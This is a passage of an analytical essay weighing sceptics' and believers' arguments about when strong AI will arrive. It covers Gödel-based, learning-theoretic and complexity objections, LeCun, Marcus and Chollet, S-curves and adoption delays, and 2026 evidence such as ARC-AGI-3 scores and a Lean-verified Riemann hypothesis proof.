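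The usual reply is that G is sure to be true only if the system is consistent. The mathematician can prove "if the system is consistent, then G is true", but the system can prove that as well. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that the system is consistent. If the system is supposed to describe her own reasoning, she doesn't know this, because people often contradict themselves, even careful logicians. Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on a set of axioms in which Bertrand Russell then found a contradiction.

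The limits that Gödel's theorems place on machines may also apply to people. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) applies results like Gödel's to language models and accepts that they also cover human reasoning if we model it as a finite system. Moravec had said that an ability brains have and computers lack would count against his view, and Lucas and Penrose thought they had found one. They would first need to show that human mathematicians are consistent and can know that they are. Even then, the gap would concern only a peculiar kind of mathematical statement that few jobs depend on.

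### A proof about learning from data

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, take a different approach. They grant that cognition is a form of computation and that a program with human-like behaviour exists. Their claim is that nobody can find it by machine learning in any realistic amount of time, and certainly not within the next few decades.

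They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D of pairs (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a person might do in it. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

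B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s, and n measures how complex the situations are. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like in any given situation, a random pick is human-like 1 percent of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program only has to beat 1 percent by a margin, ε(n), that doesn't shrink too fast as n grows. She doesn't have to succeed every time she tries. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

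To show that it is intractable, they connect it to a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved intractable:

1. In Hirahara's problem, someone supplies strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label that is also 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which.
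2. Suppose that some fast method M solved AI-by-Learning. Give M the strings as if they were situations and the labels as if they were human behaviour.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh strings. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program beats chance, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, there almost certainly isn't one.
5. M would therefore solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which is impossible. So there is no such M.

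"Intractable" here means NP-hard. No known method can solve any NP-hard problem in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Guerzhoy argues that the proof goes wrong when it gives M the labelled strings. Dr. Ingenia's method was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the proof needs a method that can learn from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Human behaviour is a very unusual distribution. A record of people's chess moves, for instance, will nearly always obey the rules of chess. A method might learn human behaviour well but fail on Hirahara's strings, in which case there is no contradiction. Van Rooij and colleagues have proved only that no fast method can learn everything learnable in principle, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

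Guerzhoy shows how flawed the proof is by applying it to other tasks. Every step works equally well if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, yet neural networks learned to label those photographs years ago. The same reasoning would even "prove" that no machine can learn to tell dark images from light ones.

One way to repair the proof might be to point out that people with pen and paper can carry out almost any procedure, including encryption designed so that nobody can work backwards from the output. Some parts of human behaviour would then be unlearnable. But learning becomes easier if the data include the person's intermediate steps, and if someone deliberately removes those steps, the task has little to do with building AI. A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, a learner's built-in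 tendency to prefer some patterns over others. Networks designed for images learned to label photographs because their bias suited photographs. Children presumably have a bias that suits human behaviour, and a machine might have one too. Guerzhoy stresses that he hasn't shown that such a machine is feasible, only that the proof doesn't rule it out.

The theorem would be a weak basis for forecasts even without this flaw. It concerns how the required resources grow as situations become more complex, and it gives no figure for situations of the size that people face. Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless infer that existing systems fail to meet even Dr. Ingenia's very low standard. This is hard to believe of LLMs, because they give sensible answers to questions most of the time, and a random string of letters almost never would. Van Rooij and colleagues respond that anyone who finds an AI very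 human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. They are right that harder tests often expose differences, but applied as a general rule, their response would let them dismiss any contrary result.

### Systems that nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the claim, first made in their earlier book, that AGI is mathematically impossible. They argue that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, and that mathematics can model complex systems only partially and approximately. They define a complex system as one that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings and has no fixed range of possible states. They conclude that no program can reproduce human intelligence, because people are such systems.

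Landgrebe and Smith's main technical idea is that human life is non-ergodic. In a non-ergodic process, the average over many cases can differ from what happens in a single case over time. They give the example of a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average gain is 5 percent a round, but a player who starts with $100 and wins exactly half of 100 rounds ends up with about 50 cents, because each win and loss together multiply her money by 0.9. Machine learning minimises the average error on past examples. If people keep creating situations unlike any in the past, Landgrebe and Smith argue, a low error on those examples does not guarantee a low error on future ones.

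They also answer the argument that a computer could simulate a brain because brains are physical. They are materialists themselves, but they argue that we can't know a brain's dynamics, because we would have to specify the state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, along with the surroundings that the brain constantly responds to. They don't claim that the dynamics would be uncomputable if we knew them.

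This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will copy a brain particle by particle, but a much weaker reason to doubt AGI, because engineers can match an ability without modelling the organ behind it. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without containing a model of him. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), a reply to Landgrebe and Smith's book, argues similarly that a perfect model of the mind may be unnecessary, and that they have shown at most that one is impractical with current mathematics. People also can learn only from the past, which may not resemble the future, and they cope imperfectly. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that machines can't do the same.

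Sceptics distrust the test scores that suggest machines are beginning to show human-level intelligence. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found material flaws in 59.4 percent of them. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the published solutions, presumably because they had seen them in training. These are serious problems for the benchmark, but they don't all inflate scores. Memorised solutions raise a model's score, while some of the flawed tests lowered it by rejecting correct answers. Even the sceptics Landgrebe and Smith say that LLMs are very effective at software engineering when people review their output carefully.

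### Which arguments evidence can test

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts arguments like these by obstacle, such as a problem that no computer can solve, one that would take a computer too long, or a confusion about categories. It finds that even the arguments precise enough to formalise are far from proofs, usually because cognitive science is too undeveloped or because a result about the worst case needn't hold for typical cases. Whether an argument implies any limit on how machines can behave matters more for forecasting.

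| Argument | What machines will never do, if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus, on rules | Show everyday skill by following written rules | A rule-based program with common sense |
| Dreyfus, on bodies | Generalise as people do without a human-like body and needs | A bodiless system with reliable everyday judgement |
| Searle | No limit on behaviour | No performance, however good |
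| Bender and Koller, on learning | Learn from text alone to answer questions about the world | Text-only models that answer them, as GPT-3 did with sums |
| Bender and Koller, on intention | No limit on behaviour | No performance, however good |
| Lucas and Penrose | Recognise every mathematical truth that people can | Evidence that people have the same limit |
| Van Rooij and colleagues | Learn to approximate human behaviour in complex situations | A learned system that stays human-like under hard tests |
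| Landgrebe and Smith | Hold open-ended dialogue and adapt to new situations as people do | Long, reliable work in unfamiliar settings |

A machine that did a lawyer's job for a year would be strong evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's predictions. A machine that couldn't do the job would be much weaker evidence for them, because people who think strong AI is possible but still decades away also expect machines to fail for now.

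## The case that strong AI is possible but not near

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), Yann LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every field, but he thinks the companies racing to build them have chosen a method that can't get there. Many researchers share his doubts about the method. Barfield (2025) reported in *Startups and academics clash* that over three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

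Sceptics who accept that strong AI is possible have to explain why trends in computing power and measured ability won't soon lead to it. Some say current systems lack something that more computing power won't supply. Others say that people misjudge which problems are hard, that the trends will flatten, or that society takes decades to make use of an invention.

### Predicting the results of actions

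LeCun thinks the missing part is a world model, which predicts how a possible action would change the current state of the world. A system with a good world model can plan in situations it has never met by predicting the results of several courses of action and picking one that reaches its goal. An LLM learns only to predict the next word of a text. LeCun grants that some newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them, but he considers this a very primitive form of the search that planning requires.

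One might hope to get a world model by training a system to predict video as LLMs predict text. LeCun worked on this for at least ten years and found it much harder. The number of words is finite, so a model can give each one a probability of coming next. Nobody knows how to do that for all possible video frames, and earlier frames don't determine details such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA):

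1. An encoder network converts each piece of video into a compact set of numbers, called a representation.
2. A predictor network uses the representation of what the system has seen to predict the representation of a hidden or later piece.
3. Training adjusts both networks together, so that the encoder drops details that nobody could predict and keeps as much as possible of the rest.
4. The training method must also prevent "collapse", in which the encoder gives the same output for every input and prediction becomes trivial.

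LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, which predicts a gas's pressure without using the positions of its molecules. There is some evidence that the approach works on a small scale. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, including LeCun, reported in *Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos* (2025) that a JEPA model's prediction error rose when objects in a video did something physically impossible.

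LeCun also argues that text contains too little data. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a Chinese news report, reports his estimate. A large LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of about three bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, which comes to 115 terabytes. The child has therefore taken in at least as much data through sight alone as an LLM gets from nearly all the public text on the internet.

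Believers can reply that bytes are a poor measure of useful information. One moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, and children who are blind from birth grow up intelligent without any visual data. Many leading models also train on images now. LeCun answers that developers chop the images into pieces and treat the pieces like words, which he says doesn't work very well.

A further argument concerns errors. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a paper LeCun co-wrote, maintain that the errors of models that produce one token at a time grow exponentially with the length of the output. In the simplest version, each token has a probability e of being a fatal mistake, so the chance that an answer of n tokens is sound is

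P = (1 − e)^n

If e, the chance of error per token, is 0.1 percent, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37 percent of the time, and an answer of 5,000 tokens less than 1 percent of the time. This assumes that mistakes can't be corrected, but models can now reread their work, run their code and fix errors. Even without such corrections, the formula sets no fixed limit on length, because halving e doubles the length at which a model succeeds half the time.

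LeCun still held his view in late 2026. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that he told an audience in Paris in September that LLMs were not a viable path to human-like intelligence. The following month, according to *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026), he pointed out that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, though teenagers learn to drive in a few hours. Teenagers already have many years of experience seeing and moving before their first lesson, which fits his point about data but makes the few hours less impressive.

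Yann LeCun's timeline is vaguer than his criticism. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his view that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects human-level AGI in "five to 10 years", according to Fortune (2026). The forecasts could overlap, because LeCun estimates only how soon researchers might be confident in their approach and sets no latest date for success. LeCun also has a stake in the outcome, as his start-up, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models.

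### Reasoning outside the training data

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and professor emeritus at New York University, thinks neural networks can't be relied on to reason. In an interview with Hoffmann, he said that the way people usually use them, they are function approximators. Such a network finds a function that fits its training examples. It tends to do well on new cases that resemble those examples and may fail on others.

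Marcus has used a simple example since the 1990s. Suppose we train a small network to copy binary numbers but show it only even ones, which end in 0. A person would see that the rule is "repeat the input", but the network, given 1111, tends to answer 1110. It learned each digit separately, and the last digit was 0 in every example, so what it learned about the other digits doesn't help with the last one. A program containing a variable ("output x, whatever x is") gets every case right.

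Marcus proposes neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. The network recognises patterns, and the symbolic part stores facts and applies its rules the same way in every case. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?* describes this as abandoning LLMs and starting again. Marcus does think AGI is reachable and, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), believes it could bring the revolution that LLMs probably never will.

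Marcus's October 2025 essay *Game over. AGI is not imminent* listed evidence that reasoning models had not fixed the problem, including an Apple paper which found that such models failed on puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi once the puzzles became long enough. Believers replied that a model can write a short program that solves the puzzle at any length.

Marcus counts that reply in his favour, since a network that writes and runs programs is using symbols. He has a point, but it weakens his case for a long wait. If an LLM with a programming tool is already a neurosymbolic system, the companies he criticises have been building neurosymbolic AI for years. To justify expecting a long delay, he has to argue that adding tools to an LLM isn't enough and that symbols must be a deeper part of its design.

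### Skill and the ability to learn

François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the ARC Prize, thinks the field has been measuring skill rather than intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can make a system almost arbitrarily skilled at a task by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with, how much experience it had and how much the new tasks differ from that experience. By this definition, a player who reaches a certain standard at a new game after 50 rounds is far more intelligent than one who needs 50 million rounds to play equally well.

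To measure this, Chollet designed a set of puzzles called ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Each has its own rule, so memorised answers should help little.

Chollet proposes building systems that search for a short program that reproduces the given examples, using a neural network to guide which programs they try first. In *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, Afifi-Sabet recalls Chollet's complaint, made before the reasoning models appeared, that OpenAI had delayed AGI by five to ten years by drawing so much money and attention to LLMs. Though sceptical of plain LLMs, Chollet said in 2025 that he had shortened his estimate for AGI from about ten years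 to about five because the newer models could adapt to unfamiliar problems.

Goldfeder and colleagues also want to judge AI by how fast it learns, but they object to calling human intelligence "general". They argue that evolution fitted people for a narrow range of tasks, and that even the best human chess player is poor by a computer's standards. Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that people have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They propose aiming for a system that can learn to exceed people at every task people can do, which is a more demanding target than strong AI.

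### How long a new method would take

Even if LeCun, Marcus and Chollet are right that LLMs lack something essential, strong AI is far off only if the replacement takes a long time to find and develop. In 2018 few people outside the field had heard of the kind of language model behind today's chatbots, yet within seven years companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it. A new method could spread at least as fast, because researchers now have far more computing power and better tools, and LLMs may help them look for it.

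On the other hand, LeCun told Manyika that an idea can take as long as thirty years to change an industry, as deep learning did. Both histories describe methods that succeeded, and many more AI methods never did. Someone who is confident that the next method will take decades is forecasting undiscovered ideas, which nobody has a good way to do.

### Misjudging what is hard

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wanted to explain why AI researchers keep expecting success soon and keep being disappointed. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she blamed four fallacies:

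- **Narrow success is a step towards general intelligence.** People hailed Deep Blue as the start of an AI revolution, but it could only play chess. Mitchell repeats a comparison by Hubert Dreyfus's brother Stuart, who likened such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.
- **Things that are easy for people are easy for machines, and hard things are hard.** DeepMind's researchers called Go one of the most challenging domains. Mitchell cites Marcus's reply that charades, which children play, is much harder for a machine.
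- **A program does what its name suggests.** Programs that "exceeded human performance" at question answering did so on a test in which every answer was a phrase in the passage supplied. They could pick out the right phrase without understanding much.
- **Intelligence is all in the brain.** Estimates such as Moravec's compare computers with the processing power of a brain. Mitchell cites evidence that thinking also depends on the body and on emotion.

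It has become harder to accuse believers of the first fallacy. Deep Blue had one skill, but a single LLM can write contracts, fix software and explain chemistry, and this breadth may itself be progress towards generality. Stuart Dreyfus's comparison works because we already know that climbing trees doesn't lead to the moon, but we don't know that LLMs can't lead to general intelligence. Mitchell's list is better as a warning against particular inferences than as an argument that strong AI is far off, because a conclusion reached by a fallacy can still be true.

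Her second fallacy is Moravec's paradox. In 1988 Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, while researchers struggled to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless to us even though they take enormous processing. Abstract reasoning is recent and people are bad at it, so a machine needs relatively little to match us.

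The paradox doesn't fit language very well. Children learn to speak without lessons, which suggests that speech should be hard for machines, and for decades it was. LeCun now says that language "turns out to be easy". Moravec's evolutionary explanation is consistent with this, since language also evolved recently, but few people used it to predict that computers would master conversation before housework.

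Believers have another explanation, which is that people have written trillions of words but nobody has kept a comparable record of how hands move. If so, robots mainly need more recordings or better simulations, which companies can pay for. Most people also define strong AI in terms of intellectual work, so a machine might qualify before it could fix a sink. Moravec himself remained a believer because he expected computers to become powerful enough for sight and movement too.

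### Exponentials and S-curves

Theodore Modis doesn't claim that AI lacks any particular ability. His objection is to the shape of the believers' curve. Growth in nature, he argues, follows an S-curve because something always runs out. The usual equation for one is

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/M)

Here x is the quantity that grows, r is its initial growth rate and M is the ceiling. While x is tiny compared with M, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. As x approaches M, that term approaches zero and growth stops.

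Suppose that some measure of AI ability starts at 1 and at first doubles every year. One forecaster expects it to double for ever, and another expects an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000:

| Year | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

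If measurements can be off by 10 percent, nobody can tell the curves apart until year 7, but by year 15 one forecast is more than 30 times the other. With a ceiling of a million, the curves would look the same for about 17 years, so early data can't show where the ceiling is either.

This counts against sceptics as much as believers. Everyone, including Kurzweil, agrees that each technology eventually levels off, so the question is whether AI will do so below the human level. If the human level is 200 on this scale, the S-curve reaches it only about four months after the exponential, but if it is 2,000, the S-curve never reaches it. Modis would need an independent reason to put the ceiling low, such as a shortage of data, electricity or money.

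Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, listed turning points from the Big Bang to the internet and fitted an S-curve on which change was fastest around the end of the twentieth century and would slow from then on. Kurzweil answers that a new technology starts a new curve when an old one flattens. Believers can also cite an argument, which Fisher and Severini trace to Vernor Vinge, that superintelligent machines would bring such an advantage that people would stop at nothing to build them first. This rivalry would give people a reason to keep looking for the next technology, but it can't guarantee that there is one to find.

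### Ideas that get harder to find

Growth could also slow because each improvement takes more research than the last. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers. Chip density had grown by about 35 percent a year since the early 1970s, but by 2014 sustaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers, so their productivity had fallen by a factor of more than 18. Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in farming and medicine. Kurzweil's model of accelerating returns assumes that research productivity stays constant.

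Believers reply that chips still improved exponentially because companies kept hiring. The number of human researchers can't keep rising 18-fold forever, but if AI systems can do research, their number could grow along with computing power. That would sustain exponential progress only if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. In a simple model, the growth rate of a technology's level A is proportional to S × A^(–β), where S is research effort and a larger β means that ideas get harder to find faster. For chips, research effort had to rise by about 7 percent a year to sustain growth of 35 percent a year, so β is about 0.2.

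If AI did the research and S grew in proportion to A, the growth rate would be proportional to A^(1–β). Growth would speed up if β were below 1, as it is for chips, and slow down if β were above 1. Bloom and colleagues estimated a β of about 3 for the American economy as a whole, so growth there would slow even with automated researchers. It's unclear whether chips or the whole economy is the better guide to AI research, which also needs expensive experiments that extra researchers can't replace.

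### From invention to adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI methods are improving quickly. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that its effects will still take decades to arrive. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but did so gradually and under human control. They separate stages that forecasts often run together:

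- Invention produces new methods, such as more capable LLMs. It can move fast.
- Use requires someone to turn a method into a product that works reliably for a particular purpose. This takes longer, because many problems appear only in real conditions.
- Adoption happens when people and organisations change how they work, and sometimes the law, to take advantage of the product. This is usually the slowest stage.

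One of their examples is a program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer reported good results, but in hospitals it missed about two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. The inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its successes came after a doctor had spotted the problem. Electricity shows why adoption takes so long even when a product works. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

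Wide use of AI can also make its effects look larger than they are. By 2024 about 40 percent of American adults had tried generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that people used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

Believers answer that AI, unlike electricity, can do some of the adapting itself. A system that could read a company's files, join its meetings and learn its habits would need far less reorganisation than a motor did. They add that AI companies can use their own systems for research without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt them. This second argument is a strong reason to think that Narayanan and Kapoor's stages would do little to delay the first strong AI. It is a weaker reason to expect most people to notice the change soon afterwards, since a hospital would still require evidence, training and someone to hold responsible.

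### Moving the bar

Believers often complain that sceptics change the test whenever a machine passes it. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, speculated in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, sceptics decided that chess didn't require general intelligence after all. They came to the same conclusion about Go, conversation and professional exams. If every success shows only that the task was easier than it looked, no evidence could count against the sceptics' view.

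Sceptics answer that the earlier tests were poor measures, and they were plainly right about chess. Hofstadter had assumed that only a general intelligence could play so well, but Deep Blue could do nothing else. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly object to the bar exam as a measure because lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. This defence is most convincing when the sceptic can point to how the machine passed, as with the question-answering programs. It is weaker when the system also does well on thousands of other tests, and weakest when the only sign that a test was poor is that a machine passed it.

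Believers also change the standard, usually by lowering it. Goldfeder and colleagues cite articles from 2023 and 2026 claiming that AGI or human-level AI had already arrived, and they blame the confusion on the many definitions in use. But some sceptics' tests have hardly changed. In 2010 Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed that a machine should be able to walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. LeCun set much the same standard in 2026 when he compared robots with 10-year-olds.

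Chollet expects to keep designing new tests, and he says AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Under this rule, how long each new test lasts is also evidence about how near AGI is. His original puzzles lasted about five years. On the third version, released in March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1 percent at first. Less than six months later, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported a like-for-like score of 62.7 percent in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

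## The points on which the two sides part, and the evidence on each

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger dispute. Three cruxes divide most believers from the sceptics who accept that strong AI is possible: whether high test scores carry over to unfamiliar problems and real work, whether AI can speed up AI research enough for each advance to hasten the next, and whether AI's abilities or people's willingness to adopt it will determine the pace of change.

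An observation helps settle a point of disagreement only if the two sides differed beforehand on how likely it was. If both expected it, neither has a reason to change its view. Much of the evidence people cite, including most benchmark scores, fails this test.

### Test scores

Believers expect that once a system can solve hard, unfamiliar test problems, it will soon become useful in most intellectual jobs. Sceptics expect a wide gap to remain between test performance and usefulness at work, because most jobs are messier than tests.

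Chollet's ARC puzzles should be a fair guide to how systems handle the unfamiliar. When ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, came out in March 2025, leading models scored a few percent at most. In February 2026, Google announced a score of 77.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The best AI score had reached 30 percent by July, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September.

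Astra scored 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent on the same day, using two different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each state of the game and passes back its moves. A model can take in only so much text at once, so in a long game some earlier moves have to be left out. The lower score came from a standard harness that works the same way for every company's models, which makes it the right score for comparing Astra with other models. OpenAI designed memory features for the harness that produced the higher score. That score is a better guide to what a customer could get from Astra with those features switched on, though a sceptic can fairly say that human engineers supplied part of the ability. The ARC Prize Foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

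Mathematics tests followed the same pattern. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems run by Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that the best score was about 5 percent in July 2025 and that Astra reached 97.6 percent in September 2026. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate the best systems. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch revised FrontierMath between them, correcting errors in 42 percent of its problems and reducing Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43.

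These gains are remarkable, but they should change people's views less than one might think. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement published in November 2025, sets out where *AI as Normal Technology* agrees with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. Both sides thought it possible that AI would saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, perhaps even ARC-AGI-3. The results came a little early for both. Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, had already said that saturation wouldn't make the underlying work easy to automate, while the *AI 2027* side thought that some tests, especially those built from AI research tasks, were good evidence about real research.

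### The Riemann hypothesis

A result in November 2026 separated people's expectations much better. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns a function whose zeros control how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all of these zeros, apart from a well-understood "trivial" set, have a real part of 1/2.

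A computer check is only worth having if the code proves the right theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, described four checks:

1. The statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, where experts had already vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and all got the same exported proof.
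3. Two independent tools compared Mathlib's statement with the theorem that the code proves and found them identical, so Alpöge hadn't proved something easier by mistake.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

The communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his own checks and found no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The verified code also proves a generalised hypothesis for a wider family, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broader conjectures about other L-functions.

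Mathematicians have confirmed that the theorem is true, but they are still working out why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in formal proof, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years. Some outlets reported that the written proof ran to 250,000 pages, but Alpöge later said he had been joking.

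Few experts had expected a proof so soon. Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that in October Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had said the problem needed something beyond current AI. Tao thought people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing believer in strong AI who fears it, says in a comment in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. Claude couldn't have memorised the answer, because nobody had one, so the proof is strong evidence against the view that language models can only rearrange solutions they have already seen.

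The proof is weaker evidence about strong AI. Alpöge wrote that he had guided the work to a promising approach before Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, so a skilled person chose the direction. Zador, who isn't a mathematician, likens Claude's approach to Deep Blue's search through chess positions and says that the proof seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics. Before the proof appeared, the philosopher Toby Ord had argued that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Marcus could point out that Lean's checker is a symbolic program, so Claude and Lean together look rather like the hybrid he recommends.

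Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively. If he's right, the important question is how much intellectual work can be tested that way. Lean rejects a faulty proof at once, but a bad business strategy may look sensible for years.

### Finished work

Software is a middle case, because a computer can check whether code runs but not whether anyone wants it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

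A simple formula shows how such a large gain can shrink. If coding makes up a share c of the work behind a release, and AI makes coding s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − c) + c/s)

If a 180 percent rise in activity means that coding is 2.8 times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1.3 when c is about 36 percent. On this reading, AI did little for the other 64 percent, such as deciding what to build, testing it and getting people to agree. The real causes may differ, since some of the extra code may have been unnecessary. But the formula explains why believers can see a nearly threefold gain, and sceptics a modest one, in the same office.

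Research is harder to score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors may have been hard to please after months of work on the same questions. Stronger models have also come out since. Still, the agents failed at the part of research that Ord had said we could learn little about from mathematics results.

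Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, makes a similar point using AI companies' own records. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's time horizon with the length of the real research tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI. At an 80 percent success rate, the length of those real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would suggest. Naam reports that Google's data also show messier work and shorter tasks than the forecasts do. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, and a few months is a short period from which to infer a growing gap.

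A more intelligent model is also not always more useful. Mowshowitz, who takes the possibility of imminent superintelligence very seriously, judged in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra was smart but had become worse in many practical ways, and he mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. This is one person's experience, but it concerns practical differences that benchmarks miss.

AI would persuade sceptics only if it produced open-ended work that experts accepted without knowing who did it. Repeating the Kirgis study on 50 papers, with human and AI results mixed, would be a good test. Believers should lengthen their timelines if new models keep breaking records on tests while the length of real tasks they can finish hardly grows.

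### Whether AI research can feed on itself

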